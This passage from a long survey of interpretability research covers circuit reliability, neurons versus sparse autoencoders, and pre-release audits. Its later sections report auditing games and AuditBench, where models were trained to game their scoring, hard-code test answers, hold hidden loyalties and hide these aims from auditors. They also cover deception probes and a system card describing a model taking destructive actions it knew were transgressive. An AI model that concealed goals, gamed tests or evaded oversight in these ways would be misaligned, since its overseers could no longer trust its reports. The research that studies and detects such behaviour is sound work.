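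Méloux and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit report its average overlap across at least 100 resamples. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The recommendation to report the figure is easier to defend than the threshold, since nobody has shown that 80% separates reliable explanations from unreliable ones.

### Different circuits, same computation

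Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits were all parts of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this can happen. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to answer D. They kept the rule the same but drew the words in the sequences from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed set. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights.

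The models seemed to handle rare and common words by the same mechanism, although the circuits looked different enough that an analyst could easily have concluded otherwise. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band also helped with words from the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common words showed that these were interchangeable too. Even repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits that did the same job.

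A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. The researchers therefore trained small networks to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. They confirmed that the rules used different components, and their method detected the difference. They also found that a common way of testing circuits had hidden the problem. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, including those the program had rejected. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

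To test whether different circuits might share one mechanism, Mahale checked whether the circuits in the GPT-2 study got the same examples right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each circuit was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits were not interchangeable.

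That conclusion is convincing for the circuits that barely worked, because they could hardly share a mechanism for a task they did not perform. It is less convincing for the most accurate ones. If two circuits are each right 95% of the time, kappa depends on whether they make the same few mistakes, and circuits with the same basic mechanism might still fail on different examples.

The two studies also used different software. Mahale used fast approximations, while Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, a slower program that tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. They report that ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy in their larger models, while circuits of the same size from a leading approximation kept 2% to 15%. So it is quite possible that good circuits from one method share a mechanism while circuits of mixed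 quality from several methods do not. Repeating Mahale's comparison with only the circuits that perform nearly as well as the full model would help settle this.

Even if all the good circuits shared one mechanism, a company's report could still mislead. One analyst might place a computation in "early layers" and another might place the same computation in "late layers", and a regulator would think they disagreed. A description of the computation itself, such as "the model discards the name that occurs twice", might be more stable than a list of parts, but the analyst would need separate evidence for it.

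Another response is to report only the connections that appear across many analyses. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applied up to 25 combinations of cut-offs to the same connection scores and kept the connections that appeared every time. For two models with one to two billion weights, this left circuits about 40 times smaller than the set of connections found under at least one combination. Transferring the activations of a circuit's components from one prompt to another moved the answer 57% as far as transferring those of every candidate component. Random components moved it 20% as far. The method takes little computation to discard doubtful connections, but Parekh varied only the cut-offs, so the connections it keeps can still depend on how the analyst altered the prompts. In Mahale's study, fixing the cut-off reduced the flip rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

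### Two teams and one small network

Separate teams of researchers have disagreed about how to interpret the same, much simpler network. The network learned to combine *permutations*, or reorderings, of five objects. There are 120 permutations, and doing one after another has the same effect as doing a single permutation. The network receives two permutations and has to output that single equivalent. It has one hidden layer, and researchers can test all 14,400 possible inputs.

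Mathematicians can represent each permutation by a matrix, a grid of numbers, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network does exactly this. If ρ(a) is the matrix for permutation a, they argued that the network gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

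where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ exactly undoes a and b, the product is the matrix for "no change", and the score is as high as it can be. Scores of this kind for two sets of matrices explained 85% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing the parts of the network that the theory treated as noise did no harm.

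*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. It found that the neurons sort permutations into *cosets*, families such as "all permutations that move object 1 to position 5". Each neuron receives one number from each input. The two numbers cancel when the combined permutation belongs to the neuron's family, so if the neuron is active, the permutation is not in that family. There are 25 such families for five objects and five positions, and knowing which ones a permutation belongs to identifies it.

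Stander and colleagues found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in one trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They thought most of the other evidence for the matrix theory fitted their own theory equally well. They also tested their theory by intervening in 128 networks. Under their theory, the numbers from the two inputs should still cancel if the signs of both are reversed, and accuracy stayed at 100% when they did this. Reversing the sign for only one input should ruin the calculation, and accuracy fell to zero.

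*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both teams had missed. The neurons do use the matrices, which shuffle a small set of arrows among themselves, much as rotating a square moves each corner to another corner's position. Permutations that send a given arrow to the same place form a coset, which explains the families. Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine to give the answer.

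The third team also used a stricter test. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network, faster than trying every input. The program has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, which lowers the guarantee. On 100 networks, the new explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of them, and the team could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either.

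Wu and colleagues then repeated the coset team's interventions on a network where they knew the coset theory was wrong, and got results in the same direction as before. An explanation can evidently pass well-designed causal tests and still be wrong. A poor guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, since the researchers may have translated a good explanation badly. Wu and colleagues' own account covers only about half of the networks.

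Mathematicians have since built on this work. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats the matrix and coset accounts as unified, and describes part of its own construction as essentially equivalent to the third team's main claim. This is encouraging, but it took three research teams to explain half of the networks in a set, each with one hidden layer, on a task that mathematicians understand completely. An auditor of a language model has no comparable theory of the task and can't test every input.

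### Guidelines by continuous review

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this dispute to argue that the field needs agreed ways to audit its experiments. Peer reviewers had accepted both conflicting papers. Useful criticism often appears later, in forum comments, chat servers and private messages, where an outside auditor is unlikely to find it. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and objections to particular claims, and could revise them at any time.

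Researchers would develop guidelines from this record. One might propose that everyone who swaps activations should try several kinds of altered prompt and report how much the result varies. Others would argue for or against the rule and link to experiments. An auditing body that adopted the rule could then see the evidence behind it. One of the paper's precedents is a biology standard that lists the minimum information scientists must report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once. Software would also track which assumptions each claim depends on, and if someone refuted an assumption, it would warn readers about every claim that relied on it.

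Lan and colleagues are wary of turning any of this into a checklist, because a study could pass a list of tests and seem more rigorous than it is. They want "Guides, not Doctrines", with minimal requirements, and say that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. They answer the objection that standards would stifle new ideas by saying that the community should remove any rule that lacks a good empirical reason.

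Their main example supports the warning better than the case for guidelines. They attribute the conflict over permutations partly to inconsistent methods, but the second team had deliberately copied the first team's set-up. It had also run causal interventions, which the proposed guidelines would include. The coset explanation would probably have passed a checklist. A public record of failed replications might have helped more, because readers would have learned early on that another team could not find the matrix multiplication.

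The platform is still a proposal. It would need many active users, but according to the paper, researchers currently gain little prestige or career benefit from checking small parts of other people's work.

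## Neurons and learned features: the dispute over what to measure

The analysts who found different circuits in GPT-2 small at least agreed on which components and connections a circuit could contain. Researchers do not agree on where a network represents concepts. Many of them began by studying single neurons. From about 2023 they mostly turned to the features that sparse autoencoders learn, and in 2026 several groups went back to neurons. An auditor who receives a list of a model's concepts would need to know whether it describes neurons or learned features, and whether another analyst would have found the same ones.

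### Three concepts in two neurons

Early researchers named a neuron by looking at the inputs that made it most active. This often worked, but one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic* because they seem to have several unrelated meanings.

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across several neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three concepts. It could use (1, 0) for late payment, (−0.5, 0.87) for Hebrew text and (−0.5, −0.87) for DNA sequences. On a graph, these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. If several concepts are present, their patterns are added together. To read one concept, the next layer multiplies each neuron's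 value by the matching number in the concept's pattern, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Late payment reads | Hebrew reads | DNA reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hebrew | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Late payment and Hebrew | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one concept is present. When two are present, each reads at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. A network can therefore save neurons this way if its concepts rarely occur together, as these three rarely would. But neuron 1 takes part in all three concepts, so an analyst can't name it by looking at it alone.

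A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. For example, two neurons could represent two concepts with the patterns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the patterns don't interfere with each other, and there are no more concepts than neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders as the new unit

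If superposition was the cause, analysts had to look for patterns across neurons, and sparse autoencoders gave them a way to do it. In 2023 Anthropic researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who rated features and neurons without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls that the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. In another 2023 project, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure used.

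An autoencoder is built on the assumption that activations are a sum of separate features, and it produces a list of features whether or not that is true. The analyst also chooses the length of the list. One way to check the result is to compare autoencoders, as Regnault did with his instruments, after training them from different random numbers, since no analyst has a reason to prefer one set of numbers to another. In a 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point shared only a minority of their features. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued the same year that autoencoders do not find canonical units, meaning a single set of basic parts that every sound analysis would reach.

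The choice of text matters as well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for refusing requests that researchers found using chat conversations, but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Changing a feature's strength can also work on one input and fail on a similar one. On the positive side, the paper cites studies in which autoencoders trained on different models found some of the same concepts, and a coding project that used features to improve a model's handling of regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text.

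Autoencoders also miss much of the model. An analyst can test how much by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring the *loss*, which is higher when the model predicts the next word badly. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

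Researchers often reported a figure that made this look harmless. Suppose the loss is 1.5 for the intact model, 2.0 with the autoencoder and 11.5 when the analyst sets the activations to zero. The autoencoder has "recovered" 9.5 of the 10 points that zeroing adds, or 95%. But going from 1.5 to 2.0 is a serious decline in performance. Bushnaq points out that it is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements are much harder to achieve when the loss is already low. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind largely agreed, replying that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE [sparse autoencoder] quality", but still guessed that autoencoders could be useful. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes work on a new type of autoencoder and calls autoencoders a valuable tool.

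### The return to neurons

An early sign of the change was *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that a language model's own neurons were as sparse as an autoencoder's features. Sparsity had been one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay went much further, disputing the evidence from the circuit that first persuaded many researchers of superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find that circuit. In it, InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could reassemble it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. A neuron that responded to both cats and cars was apparently detecting a V shape that both have.

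Cammarata blames the confusing last layer of InceptionV1 on the network's design. After standard improvements to the design, with the same training data and model size, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes remained easy to interpret, and neurons in the smaller ones represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car. Anthropic researchers had seen a smaller effect in language models. By changing the function that neurons apply to their inputs, they raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain from 35% to 60%, although this may have made other concepts harder to find.

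Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Many neurons can take positive or negative values, so Cammarata judged the two sides, or poles, separately. About 90% of poles had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures had developed from one idea during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

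In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. They then traced what made each neuron active and how later parts of the model used its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were truly polysemantic.

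*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published later that month, looked mainly at what a neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

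These results support each other, but they are not three measurements of one quantity.

| Source | What it assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Jobs of each side of a neuron | About 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Causal roles of each neuron | Most have one role or one dominant role |
| Shone and Dunlap | Concepts a neuron adds in a single case | Two unrelated ones in about 1% of cases or fewer |

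Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An analyst who sorted neurons by the texts that activate them could count two unrelated jobs for this neuron, while one who sorted them by output would count only one, writing "John". Until researchers agree on which count they want, the percentage of "clean" neurons could vary widely depending on how "clean" is defined.

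Cammarata admits that the 90% depends on which activations the analyst ignores as too weak, and on what counts as one thing. About 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures in small samples examined more closely, counting only strong activations. Cammarata included an overall number mainly because early readers wanted one. He is somewhat against standardizing such cut-offs across neurons, since each neuron has its own natural range.

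### Replies to the neuron results

Sparsity was the easiest of these claims for outsiders to check. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models. The test kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons a model needed for each *token* (a word or piece of a word). In each of four families of ordinary models, larger models needed more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total.

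| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number in that share grew about 20-fold. The allowance is a percentage of the loss, so it is a little stricter for large models, which start with a lower loss (2.9% of 3.0 is 0.087, while 2.9% of 2.0 is 0.058). That could explain part of the increase, but hardly all of it. Each of the 286,000 neurons might still have one clear function. Cammarata would then be right about neurons, but an analyst would have far too many to read.

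The reply also recalculated the figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had kept 7.8% of the neurons in the blocks that the router chose, but had left untouched another block that is always on. With that block included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss limit. All three percentages are correct, but each is unclear unless the report states what it is a percentage of. In two other models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the text, and inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this happens in Goodfire's.

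Other critics objected to the breadth of Cammarata's conclusion. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Potts made his criticism before Tigges and colleagues published their data, which weaken it. Hilton's figure concerns a different question, since someone could know what every neuron responds to and still not understand how a model plans an answer.

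testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomed the findings but noted that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether they apply to models with unpublished designs. There is also contrary evidence from an older image network, AlexNet. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explained AlexNet less completely than its principal components, which are the patterns across neurons that vary most from image to image. AlexNet is old, and Cammarata's argument is partly that newer designs are cleaner, so both findings may be correct.

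### Benchmarks and scientific criteria

A shared benchmark can settle narrower disputes. SAEBench runs different autoencoders through the same tests, and MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods for finding circuits and for locating the variables a model uses. Shared tasks keep researchers from each choosing the test that suits their own method. But a benchmark shows only which method did better on its tasks, by a standard of success that someone had to choose. An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately with features that nobody can explain, or produce clear features that leave out much of the model. The right balance depends on what the user needs, so a benchmark alone can't determine it.

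Shone and Dunlap made practical comparisons of this kind in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour, so the best unit can depend on the task, even within one set of experiments.

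Lee and colleagues used more general criteria. An interpretability claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that the same mechanism turns up again and the explanation survives small changes. It should also predict how the model will behave on new kinds of input. Their paper, from May 2026, rates four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
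|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model has to make its decision through concepts that experts chose beforehand, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. Attention methods look at which earlier words a model draws on. No family meets all three criteria. The researchers rated the families by their own judgement, without a scoring rule or a common experiment, so another panel could well change a "maybe". The "no" for the reproducibility of autoencoders has the most direct support, from the tests with different random starting points. The table does not rate neurons. Analysts don't have to train them, so two laboratories with the same model will always have the same neurons, though they may describe them differently.

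### Whether interpretability has a paradigm

Thomas Kuhn used the word *paradigm* for the set of assumptions, methods and model achievements that scientists in a mature field share. A paradigm lets them do what he called "normal science", solving detailed problems without constantly arguing about the foundations. If interpretability has no paradigm, a standard might lock in one school's assumptions before the field has chosen between competing schools.

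Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2025 that the field does have a paradigm. The events of 2026 can support either side. For several years many researchers shared a theory (superposition), a standard tool and a set of famous examples, which is much of what Kuhn meant by a paradigm. On this view, the trouble with autoencoders is the sort of crisis that paradigms go through. But Cammarata describes two rival ways to do interpretability, one that studies the network directly and one that first extracts a list of features, and reserves the phrase "normal science" for the first. Tigges and colleagues similarly write that working with learned features delays the start of normal science. People who disagree about when normal science can begin don't seem to share a paradigm now.

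The largest teams have meanwhile moved away from the goal that made the choice of unit so important. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down completely into interpretable parts. It now gives priority to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey's reasons include real incidents of misbehaviour and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. These reasons concern the need for safety work and leave open whether models can be broken down completely.

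The question about paradigms matters less for writing standards than it may seem. Regnault worked without an accepted theory of heat, though he knew which objects he was comparing.

### Testing claims without an agreed unit

A method standard for features would have to define what counts as a feature. It could specify one autoencoder, one set of training texts and one random seed, so that every laboratory got the same list of features. But much of that list would change with a different seed. Laboratories were able to standardize the HbA1c test before chemists had defined HbA1c because the old and new numbers rose and fell together, so one could be converted to the other. Two lists with mostly different features can't be converted this way. Using neurons avoids the problem of the seed, but anyone writing a standard for naming them would still have to decide whether the "John" neuron has one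 meaning or two.

Testing what a claim predicts requires much less agreement. Suppose the bank's supplier says that a certain unit represents late payment and makes refusals more likely. If so, the unit should be active on new applications that mention missed payments, and inactive on one that says the applicant arrived late for an interview. Switching it off should reduce refusals among late payers and change little for everyone else. The auditor can run these tests whether the unit is a neuron, an autoencoder's feature or a pattern across a whole layer.

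Lee and colleagues show why the new cases must differ from the old ones. Suppose a translation model is trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and one of its neurons makes it choose the masculine word in Spanish. Because "doctor" and "male" always occur together in that text, an analyst could repeat the study on it many times and never learn which one the neuron represents. If the neuron responds to profession, the model is biased, but if it responds to the stated gender, the model is translating correctly. The analyst could tell which by testing a sentence about a female doctor.

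Tigges and colleagues have run tests of this kind. They gave a second model a short description of a neuron and asked it to predict when the neuron would be active. The second model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When it simulated a neuron's strong activations word by word, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Researchers also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

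The 95% is easier to reach than it sounds because the comparison is with random text. Qwen3-32B has a neuron for the Titanic, and almost any description of it would separate passages about the Titanic from recipes and football reports. A harder test would use passages about other shipwrecks. Cammarata says the neuron also activates, more weakly, on voyages in general and on steam engines, so the description "Titanic" might do much worse on that test.

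Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. If they are right, an auditor could compare how well an explanation made of neurons and one made of features each fit the model. The better-fitting explanation might still not be the only good one, as the 85 perfect circuits in the small XOR network showed.

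## Probes and planted-behaviour tests: interpretability in pre-release audits

An auditor who checks a model before its release mostly wants to find serious faults that the developer has missed, and may not need to know which of several good explanations is right. Researchers can test a method for this job by deliberately putting a fault into a model and seeing whether people who use the method find it. Such tests are the strongest case for using interpretability in audits today, because they have a known answer and don't require prior agreement on what counts as a circuit or a feature.

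### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and other teams try to discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people also cannot play again once they know the answer.

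AuditBench gets around this by using an AI agent as the auditor and giving it 56 models to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. They planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model had shown the behaviour.

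Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which made the auditor's job too easy. The researchers therefore collected the confessions, rewrote them to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. In a stricter variant, they also penalized the original confessions. They made 56 models in total by combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession.

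The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. *Internal* tools read or change the model's activations. They included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and steering, which adds a pattern to the activations to push the model towards, for example, honesty. *Behavioural* tools use only text, but they need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window allows. One makes the model begin its reply with words the agent has chosen, another has it write the user's next message, and a third has it continue a plain text with no chat format.

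At the end the agent made ten guesses, and a language model checked whether any was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | Type | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None, only chat | Behavioural | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | Behavioural | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Behavioural | 53.2% |
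| Choosing the start of the reply, with a helper model | Behavioural | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Behavioural | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent, which made a large difference because the agent seldom used the tools well by itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it.

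Averaged over all five internal tools, the results depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none (about 34% with or without) |
| Documents | Stricter | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | Down 3.8 points |

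Each tool had 224 runs on each type of model, so chance could shift a success rate by around 3 percentage points. The losses in the last two rows may therefore be due to chance. The best behavioural tools beat plain chat by 16 points or more, which is much too large a gap for chance to explain.

Internal tools did help in some cases. The agent found one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and regulation, and in 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two behavioural tools. The researchers had also used this model while adjusting their tools, so these results probably overstate how well all the tools work.

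Some failures were the agent's fault. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Anthropic released it, and a stronger agent or a human expert might have done better. AuditBench therefore measures how well a tool works for a particular user. Auditors need to know this, but the ranking of tools could change as agents improve.

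A more important gap for audits is that the scoring does not measure how often investigators would report a fault in a sound model. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right, so the results show only how often investigators find a fault that is there. False reports are a real risk, since steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

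### Planted behaviours as reference materials

A model with a planted behaviour works much like the mixtures of pure HbA1c and glucose-free haemoglobin that chemists made to check blood tests. In both cases, the makers know what a test should find because they put it there. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, so other laboratories can test methods on the same ones.

The bank's auditor could use the idea directly. Someone could train a few copies of the loan model to refuse applicants from certain postcodes, mix them with untouched copies, and give them all to the analysts unlabelled. Counting the analysts' misses and false accusations would give two error rates, of which AuditBench supplies only one. The test could check the claim "this model uses postcodes" but not "these 20 components carry the postcode", because the trainer knows what the altered copies do but not which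 components do it.

The main objection is that planted faults may differ from natural ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. They trained in each behaviour directly and narrowly, and other researchers have found that such training changes a small part of a model's internal activity in ways that are easy to read. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training could be spread more widely and harder to find.

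Clinical chemists had the same difficulty with preserved blood, which affected readings differently depending on the method. In AuditBench, too, a tool's success depended on how the researchers had prepared the model. Plain-text continuation with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training, probably because continuing a document resembles their training. Its advantage was much smaller for models that had learned from conversations. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

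Nobody knows which of these groups is most like the next commercial model, so a 58% success rate on AuditBench is not an estimate of what an audit would find in practice. A poor result is more informative, because if planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, there is little reason to expect a method that misses them to find natural ones.

NGSP solved the problem of preserved blood by comparing laboratories on fresh samples. In audits, the equivalent of a fresh sample would be an unplanted fault that somebody later confirmed by other means. Such cases are rare, though developers documented several in 2026.

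### Deception probes

Researchers can also test a probe against known answers, and because it produces a numerical score, its errors are easy to count. To detect deception, they fit the probe to replies that a person or another model has labelled honest or deceptive, then choose a score above which a new reply counts as deceptive. They usually summarise the probe's performance with AUROC, the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph.

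*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that were using software tools under pressure. It distinguished falsification, concealment and equivocation.

| What the probe looked for | AUROC | False alarms | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 2% | 56.8% |
| Falsification | 0.979 | 1% | 18.9% |
| Any of the three | 0.943 | 2% | 35.9% |

An AUROC of 0.979 is far better than the polygraph's median of 0.86 in the laboratory, but the probe missed more than four fifths of the deceptive runs when the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while an auditor who checks many replies can use only the strictest. Most of the deceptive examples were falsifications, so the fall to 35.9% for the wider target suggests that the probes are considerably worse at detecting the other two kinds of deception.

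The two percentages in each row also have different denominators. One is a share of deceptive runs, each of which is a whole task, while the false-alarm rate is a share of single turns within a task. If a task takes 20 turns and the errors are independent, a 2% false-alarm rate per turn means about a third of honest runs would set off at least one alarm.

Suppose a developer ran such a probe over a million replies, 100 of them deceptive, and it caught 56.8% of the deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones. It would flag about 57 deceptive replies and 20,000 honest ones, so almost every alarm would be false, as with the polygraph.

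The agent was Gemini, Google's model, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, another model that the researchers used to process Gemini's transcripts. This is convenient for outside auditors, who may have transcripts but no access to the model that produced them. However, because the probe detects signs of deception in GLM's processing of Gemini's text, it doesn't show what was going on inside Gemini, which is what people usually expect a lie detector for AI to show.

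Probes also do less well when the kind of deception changes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The training data, the layer and the method of combining scores from different words all mattered less. The best single probe across all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032 over a baseline. Choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108, though the researchers chose after seeing the results. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that knowing the kind of deception in advance could give a similar gain.

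Deception probes therefore resemble the early HbA1c tests, in which laboratories measured several related quantities under similar names. If a company tells an auditor only that its deception probe has an AUROC of 0.98, the auditor still needs to know which kind of deception it detects, under what instructions, at what false-alarm rate and from which model's activations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) treats the transfer problem as one of choosing which directions in the activations a probe should use. Until someone has tested a probe on data like the auditor's own, its published error rates are only a rough guide.

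### Internal evidence in system cards

When developers release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, a long report on the tests they ran. Anthropic's use of interpretability in these cards has become more ambitious. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" several interpretability methods. By June 2026, it was using such methods to support a claim about a model. In the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5, it reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

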